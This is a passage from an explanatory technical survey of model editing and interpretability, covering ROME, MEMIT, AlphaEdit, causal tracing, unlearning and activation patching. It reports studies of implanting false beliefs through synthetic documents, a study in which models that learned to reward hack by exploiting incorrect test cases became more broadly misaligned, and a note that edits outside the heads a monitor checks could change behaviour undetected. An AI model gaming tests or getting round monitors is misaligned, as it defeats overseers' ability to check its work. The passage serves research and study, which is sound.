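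The edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. Only keys for which this product is zero escape untouched.

Take a memory with two dimensions in which $W$ is the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. We want the key $(1,0)$ to return $(0,1)$. If $C$ is also the identity, then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

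The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as we wanted, and $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. But $(0.6,0.8)$, which overlaps with the edited key, used to return itself and now returns $(0,1.4)$.

Using the true $C$ reduces the damage. Suppose the memory holds exactly two other keys, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and we compute $C$ from them.

| Key | Output before the edit | Edited with $C$ as the identity | Edited with $C$ from the other two keys |
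|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.29, 0.71) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.23, 1.17) |

The total squared error on the two old keys falls from 0.72 to 0.44, though some of it now falls on the key $(0,1)$, which the cruder edit left unchanged. ROME finds the exact edit with the smallest total squared error on old keys, but that edit can still damage other facts. The keys of similar subjects presumably overlap most, so an edit to a fact about the Space Needle puts facts about other landmarks at more risk than the rules of chess.

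### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues present it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduce its successor, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, and claim that it handles 100 times as many edits as other approaches. MEMIT inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several neighbouring MLP layers.

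MEMIT also doesn't require each new key to return exactly its new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT minimises the error on the new pairs together with the error on the old ones, which can be solved directly for a whole batch. In the example above with $C$ as the identity, equal weight on the two errors would make $(1,0)$ return $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between its old and new values. In practice, the weighting determines how close each new key's output gets to its new value.

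*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) protects the old pairs more strictly. It collects a sample of keys $K_0$ that the edit should preserve and allows only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so the memory returns the same output as before for every key in the sample. Such changes act only in the null space of the sample, the directions perpendicular to all its keys. In our example, preserving only $(0,1)$ leaves the direction $(1,0)$ free, so the edit is possible. Preserving $(0.6,0.8)$ as well leaves no free direction. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and leave many directions almost unused. AlphaEdit treats these as free, so the protection is approximate, and it doesn't extend to keys unlike those in the sample.

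### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true ones. They score edits on three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. Specificity measures whether the true answer stays more probable for neighbours, which are other subjects with the same true answer. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, "Paris" should still be more probable than "Rome" for the Louvre.

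The scores below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these facts. Constrained finetuning limits how much any one weight can change, and MEND uses a second network trained to produce edits.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained finetuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
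| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Nearly every method makes the model give the new answer to the original prompt. Plain finetuning also changes the answer for many neighbouring subjects, and constrained finetuning often fails when the prompt is reworded. ROME is the only method here that avoids both problems, and its specificity is within 3 points of the unedited model's.

The edit also affects the text the model generates. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained finetuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat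 less fluent.

These tests are fairly lenient. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would output something else. The average gap between the two probabilities was 97.9 points on the original prompts but 62.7 on the paraphrases. Specificity scores also depend heavily on which bystander facts are tested. zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, tests each edit on a randomly chosen other fact. The unedited model scored 24.2% on this test, and every method scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, including those that damage close neighbours.

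### What stricter tests found

*Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the neighbour test harder by putting the edited statement before each prompt. The model then completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". ROME had looked highly specific on the original prompts, but its score dropped sharply on these. Mentioning Rome makes "Rome" a likelier answer in any model, so the edited model should be compared with an unedited one on the same prompts. The paper also proposed measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after an edit, which includes changes in the probabilities of words other than the two candidate answers.

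An edit can also change too little. After an edit that adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model's answer about who Jack's siblings are should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences for 5,000 edits. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods, which often left the implied facts unchanged.

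ROME attaches the new value to the key for one subject's name, which may explain why an edit can fail to reach related questions. A question that doesn't name that subject may never produce that key. Both ROME and MEMIT also need separate edits for a fact and its reverse, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook."

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies the damage from editing in small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial web of facts, where the experimenters know how every entity relates to the others. Editing one fact distorted the model's representations of entities the edit did not target, including the structure it used to infer facts it had never seen, and both recall and reasoning got worse. An edit can therefore disturb unrelated facts even when it fails to update the facts that follow from it.

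The damage accumulates when researchers make one edit after another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J with MEMIT on up to 2,000 CounterFact examples, one at a time. Specificity declined continuously, as it did with ROME. ROME kept perfect efficacy until the model suddenly collapsed. MEMIT was less effective on each edit, but it was more robust to single destabilising edits and forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

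AlphaEdit can also fail after many edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) tested up to 10,000 sequential edits on a Qwen3 model. AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.5% after the smallest number of edits and 0% after 5,000. MEMIT still reached 85.3% at 5,000 edits but fell to zero at 10,000, where only the paper's own method, BetaEdit, still worked, at 78.5%. Because the paper proposes a competing method, its figures need independent confirmation. But preserving a sample of old keys evidently doesn't guarantee a working model after thousands of edits.

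### Does the model believe the new fact?

A model might repeat an implanted false fact on request but ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. The paper tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it under pressure, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

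They implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from the egregious ("Gravity follows an inverse cube law") through subtle technical errors to invented news from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each fact they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, and compared three ways of getting it into the model:

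- a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible
- AlphaEdit, after converting every clause of the description into a short edit such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F
- synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

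Slocum and colleagues tested whether models use an implanted fact by giving them tasks that depend on it indirectly. A model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should allow for more wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the fact through prompting or SDF passed, although they had more trouble applying egregious facts to practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of the story without the rest.

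Only facts implanted by SDF held up under pressure. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while SDF models usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, though they were less reliable on egregious facts. The model trained on the new law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer thinking made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, which switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

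The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because its designers built it for short statements with a clear subject and object. The method takes its key from the last token of the subject, and in a long sentence that token's activation also reflects everything before it. Without the context, however, the separate edits do not form a coherent story. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim, but this did not consistently improve its performance. Their result is better evidence about AlphaEdit's ability to implant a coherent story than about its ability to change one isolated fact.

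The internal tests used truth probes. Ordinary probes mostly classified both prompted and SDF facts as true, and classified the real facts they replaced as false. But the prompted models abandoned the same facts in debate, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

A harder test put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes on these and 20 untouched facts, each time leaving out the fact being tested. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed every SDF fact dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from just before it. Even where a probe succeeds, it may have learned a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

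*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the worry that SDF models are only pretending to believe the implanted facts, and observes that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking any other belief. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that the models are not pretending. A model instructed to pretend that a fact was true did well on direct questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. A model finetuned on chats in which it was told to pretend showed no belief in the fact once they removed the instruction. By contrast, labelling every training document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs.

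SDF is also much less targeted than ROME. It uses about 20 million tokens of text per fact and doesn't try to find where the model stores the original fact. It makes models bring up the implanted topic more often, even in answers to distantly related questions, though training on ordinary web text as well and masking a special prefix on the documents reduced this effect.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, extended SDF by training one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt, so that a new fact needs no new training. They count an answer as belief only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator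 as the training facts, and the belief was weaker than after ordinary SDF when a user pushed back. But the new method preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which SDF on a single fact reduced.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief shapes what a model learns later. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view when questioned, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate, much as in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

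Next they trained it on coding problems with incorrect test cases, where it learned to cheat. If the implanted belief had worked as intended, the cheating should not have spread into broader misconduct. But the models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. Saying in a training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the spread. In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views produced those views in models that later learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but has trouble overriding an old one. The belief in this experiment was an attitude rather than a fact about cakes or gravity, so the result may not carry over to factual edits. It does show that a model can pass the belief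 tests and still learn from later training in ways the implanted belief would not predict.

### What would a correct edit be?

All these tests depend on knowing how the rest of the model's knowledge should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) disputes that anyone knows this. Philosophers who study belief revision have worked for decades on how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs when it accepts a new one, and they haven't settled the question. Model editing researchers took the goal of logical consistency from that literature and, in Hase and colleagues' view, now face the same difficulties.

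If we edit a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, logic alone doesn't determine what else it should believe, because many different worlds are consistent with the new statement. Someone might have moved the tower, or Gustave Eiffel might have built it there, and it might or might not still have been the entrance to the Paris exhibition of 1889. Cohen and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by testing consequences that follow fairly directly, such as who counts as a sibling. Slocum and colleagues address it by writing out the false world in detail. For an inverse-cube law of gravity, for instance, their description can specify whether the year still has the same length. That makes the target clearer, but whoever writes the description chooses what else changes.

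Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing. Some concern the benchmarks. For example, earlier work edited the claim "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which is too imprecise to have clear consequences. Others concern the models. A language model can imitate many speakers with different opinions, so it isn't obvious that it has one set of beliefs to edit, or whose beliefs an edit should change.

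As a partial remedy, they built a test set from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The correct response to an edit is defined by an idealised Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. For example, if most people in the data with a certain occupation also share a certain education, then changing someone's occupation should shift the model's probability for their education by a definite amount. Language models did not meet this standard. However, the standard depends on the data the agent starts with, and nobody can calculate the correct response for facts outside such a controlled setting.

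## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

Meng and colleagues built ROME to test a claim about where GPT-2 XL stores its facts. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the activations that matter most when the model recalls a fact. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. When they edited the weights of one of these layers, the model changed its answer, and they took this as confirmation that those layers store facts.

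Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, find the same reasoning in more than a dozen studies. Researchers pick a site by some method, edit it, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. If this reasoning is sound, every successful edit is also evidence about how the model works; otherwise, it may only be a way of changing the output.

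### The causal tracing experiment

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace this fact, Meng and colleagues used denoising. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", then restored the residual stream from the clean run at one token and one layer at a time. If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run and $P_{*,\text{restored}}$ its probability after the restoration, then

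$$\text{total effect} = P - P_* \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

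The strong effect at the end of the subject's name was a new finding. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from there.

The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which parts of the network matter. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP outputs and the attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring one layer did almost nothing. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6, but attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

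In a further test, they restored the residual stream at the subject but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between layers. Information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before the rest of the network can use it.

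From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of a name, its middle MLP layers add stored information about the subject to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Some facts are exceptions to the averages. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". When it named the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

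To confirm that the MLP layers store the facts, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing identified roughly the same location.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

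Two averages can agree even if tracing doesn't show where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) therefore compared the two methods one fact at a time, using GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but the tracing effects for many facts peaked well outside the early-to-middle range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

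For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and scaled it so that 1 means full recovery of the right answer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

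If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 51%, for example, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 50%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. ROME succeeded even at layers where, according to causal tracing, the model didn't store the fact. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

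Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing adds only 0.1 percentage points once we know which layer ROME edited.

This result partly reflects how well ROME works. If nearly every edit scores above 96%, there is little variation between facts for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% of variance explained by layer presumably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the conclusion also holds for success on reworded prompts, where scores have more room to vary. Layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

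Perhaps the model spreads most facts over so many layers that any edit changes part of each one. To test this, Hase and colleagues looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

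### Changing the editing problem

Causal tracing measures how a model recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, whereas the standard editing task makes the model give a false answer to a normal prompt. Hase and colleagues suspected this mismatch might explain the missing relationship. They designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing, and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of constrained finetuning. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives the largest contribution from tracing across the four methods.

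| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Variance that tracing adds to layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely on the normal prompt | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise blurs the subject | 3.2 |

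The lack of a clear relationship between tracing effects and edit success is most surprising for Fact Erasure, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with removing it. The two were clearly related only for Fact Forcing, which has little practical use but resembles causal tracing most closely. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. In 19 of the 20 combinations of problem and method, the layer alone explained between 21% and 95% of the variance in edit success.

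These experiments used short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues say that larger models, other kinds of knowledge and other methods of locating it might give different results.

### The best possible edit at a random site

A site may look special only because the researchers used a weak edit everywhere else. To rule this out, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each site. They studied truthfulness, a general tendency, rather than individual facts. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

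Wang and Veitch started from inference-time intervention, a steering method by Li, Patel and colleagues. The method trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

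Next they let training find the edit. Instead of computing a vector from average activations, they trained the model to prefer the true answer in pairs of true and false ones, but allowed the change to act only through the chosen heads. If $r$ is the residual stream after the attention layer and $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, the edited value is

$$r' = r + (a^\top o)\,Wb$$

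Here $W$ is the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream, and $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. $Wb$ sets the direction of the change, and $a^\top o$ sets its strength on each input. Wang and Veitch set every entry of $b$ to zero except those for the chosen heads.

With this method, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads. But so did editing many of the random sets, including some that had barely affected truthfulness under the original method. The difference between selected and random heads under that method had therefore come mostly from the kind of edit.

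Since training 16 heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these worked as well as training all of them, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If truthfulness were located wherever a single head can control it, it would be in at least five places.

Only $b$ is limited to the chosen heads. The strength of the edit can still depend on every head in the layer, so an edit that acts through a single head may draw on information from the others. The study also covers only one behaviour in one small model, and it appeared as a workshop paper and blog post. Still, it shows that comparing a chosen site with random ones is not enough if the edits at the random sites are poor.

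The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give a higher probability to a prewritten true answer. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have more to do with the knowledge stored in the model than with the text it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit succeeds if it changes the model's answer, and it can do this without changing the components that produced the original answer. For example, a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute.

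As an invented example, suppose several middle layers retrieve the location of the Space Needle and together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 6. We edit a different layer so that it raises the logit of "Paris" by 10. "Paris" is now ahead by 4, which gives it a probability of about 98% if we ignore all other words. The rewrite score is also about 98%, although the original layers still add 6 to "Seattle".

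ROME is well suited to finding such an override. If other layers make "Seattle" more likely, its optimisation finds a value that compensates for them. The procedure does not require the old fact to be erased.

Hase and colleagues propose that this kind of override explains their results, because many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to do so. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. But if the conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can hold the fact and gives little evidence about whether it did so before the edit.

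It isn't clear how interchangeable the layers are. Meng and colleagues support their conjecture by citing a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues as evidence that layers can swap places with little effect. But Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. They leave testing the override explanation to future work.

There is some direct evidence that old facts survive an edit. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered the original answers after editing, both from the residual stream in intermediate layers and by rephrasing the question.

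### Stored, used and changeable

The question of where a fact is located combines three questions that need different tests.

| Question | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information stored? | Change some weights, then see whether probes, other prompts or retraining can still recover the fact | Whether a method nobody tried would recover it |
| Where does the model use it? | Restore or replace activations, as in causal tracing | Which weights produced the activation |
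| Where can it be changed? | Make the best edit of the same size at several sites | Whether any of these sites held the fact before |

The parts of a model where information can be read are not always the parts where an intervention changes its output. Lasri and colleagues could read a noun's grammatical number at the noun's position in all 12 layers of BERT, but from layer 9 onwards the model no longer used the information there. In GPT-J, the layers whose activations carry a fact don't predict which layers can be edited successfully to change it. In Alpaca-7B, changing attention heads can make answers more truthful even when probes on those heads are inaccurate.

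Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing with a similar distinction. They think tracing does reveal where a model's activations carry factual information, but that where best to edit the model is a separate question. Tracing also helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Since an edit that works at almost any layer can't confirm that a particular layer stores the fact, their results remove one argument for Meng and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, but they don't refute it.

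An edit could still provide better evidence if researchers made more comparisons. According to Hase and colleagues, most studies that check a location by editing it don't show whether edits work better where the method used to find the location gives a stronger signal, whether changing that component is necessary for the effect, or whether editing another component would work just as well.

Someone who only wants to change a model's answer can edit any site that works, whether or not the fact was stored there. But a monitor that checks a few attention heads for signs of untruthfulness is reliable only if those heads are necessary for that behaviour. Otherwise, as Wang and Veitch point out, changes elsewhere in the model could alter its behaviour without the monitor detecting them.

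### Editing the lookup mechanism

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) agrees that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but argues that other ways of locating facts do better. It distinguishes two stages of recall. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components pick out the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to favour extraction components, because these affect the answer directly. If an edit changes only the extraction stage, the fact remains in the residual stream, so a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

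They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rises steeply, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching there, first to find the components that directly affect the logits and then to find the MLP layers that act through these components.

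Guo and colleagues then finetuned only the chosen components, with extra training to preserve other facts and general language ability. In one task, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer.

| Weights trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
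| Components chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| All components | 0.0 | 19.6 |

After the components selected by attribution patching were trained, the models never gave the right sport on the original prompt, but they still picked it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions, so the knowledge had clearly survived. Training the lookup MLPs gave the lowest multiple-choice score, though training all components came fairly close. Guessing among the four sports would give 25%, so a score of 11% may mean that the models learned to avoid the answer "basketball" as well as forgetting who plays it.

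The advantage was larger when the researchers edited the model to assign a new sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new sport more often after edits to the lookup MLPs than after edits to components chosen in other ways, by more than 40 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly lost facts after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But editing all components, all MLPs or random components did about as well in this test as editing the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact, retraining recovered less than about 7% of the facts whichever components had been edited, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

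Probes gave similar results. After edits based on the output methods, a probe could still read the athlete's true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, even though the model now output a different one. We would expect this if the edit had overridden the fact in later layers. After edits to the lookup MLPs, the probes detected the old sport less often and the new one in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training all components, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as training the lookup MLPs.

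These results are better evidence about storage than a high rewrite score, because they test whether the old fact is still there. But they aren't conclusive, since an edit to early layers may be more robust only because every later component receives the changed information, wherever the original fact was stored. Editing random MLPs partly controls for this, and it sometimes worked as well as editing the lookup layers, which weakens the case that the fact is stored in those layers in particular.

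The results also conflict less with Hase and colleagues' than they first appear to. Guo and colleagues did not predict the best layer for each fact. In each model, they chose one group of early layers and edited it for all the athletes. This resembles Hase and colleagues' advice to pick a generally good layer and ignore the tracing result for the individual fact. Guo and colleagues' two stages also resemble the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022. The general account of recall has therefore held up better than the use of causal tracing to choose where to edit. Guo and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

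### Recent evidence on where models can change

Two 2026 preprints, neither published in peer-reviewed form, suggest that the best place to change a model depends on the method and on what the model has to learn.

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained models on new facts while limiting the changes to a quarter of the layers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on new wordings of the facts and on questions that required it to apply them in new ways.

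| Layers trained | Facts learned (%) | Applied in new ways (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4 | 20.4 |
| Late | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| All | 89.6 | 82.0 |

Late layers also did better than middle ones, and in all five models tested they did better than early layers at applying facts in new ways. This may not contradict the studies that favour early-to-middle layers, because the tasks are different. Ramnauth and Scassellati added invented facts through LoRA, whereas ROME replaces existing facts with a calculated change to a single MLP matrix, and Guo and colleagues finetuned existing weights to overwrite what the model knew.

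Other layers worked best for other kinds of learning. Of the three groups, early layers were best for learning a new word for a familiar concept, with 97.2% accuracy compared with 99.7% when all layers were trained. When the model had to learn a rule for how to behave in certain situations, late layers were best for learning the action and middle layers for learning when not to take it. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret their results as showing how the effects of interventions differ by layer, and they warn against treating the groups of layers as separate modules.

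*Through the Looking Glass (2026)* tests edits to attention as an alternative to editing the MLP layers, which most methods change. By its criterion for installing a new behaviour, 10% of edits to attention succeeded, compared with 32% of edits to MLP units. An attention head mixes information from several positions, which dilutes any change to the information it carries. Edits to attention worked when they also changed which positions the head attends to, at a strength suited to that head. The paper concludes that MLP layers are a reasonable default for editing, but not the only option.

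It may still be possible to use a model's internals to predict how an individual fact will respond to a change. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues note that the same unlearning procedure reliably erases some training examples and leaves others intact. They attribute part of the difference to the circuits that produce the model's predictions, and they propose a score based on these circuits to estimate, before any unlearning, how hard each example will be to remove. A developer could use such a score to decide which facts to check more thoroughly after an edit, even if it couldn't identify the weights that store them.

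## Can an intervention give the right answer for the wrong reason?

A successful edit may work only by overriding the components that normally produce an answer. Activation patching can also mislead, even though it inserts values that the model computed on another input. A layer's activation carries many pieces of information at once, so researchers often patch only the direction that seems to carry the one they are studying. The result combines parts of two activations in a way the model may never produce on ordinary text.

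*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change the output as expected, but through a pathway that is normally inactive.

### How an unused direction can carry a signal

Let $h$ be the activation in the current run, $h'$ the activation in the run we patch from, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching along $v$ gives

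$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

This replaces the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third coordinate carries the signal to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5.

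| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second coordinates | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction must have length 1, so $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, and adding that multiple of $v$ adds 2 to each of the first two coordinates. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third coordinate.

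Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. The patch uses the difference between the two runs in the disconnected coordinate to make the dormant one nonzero. Patching the full values of both coordinates has no effect on the output, because the dormant one is 0 in both runs.

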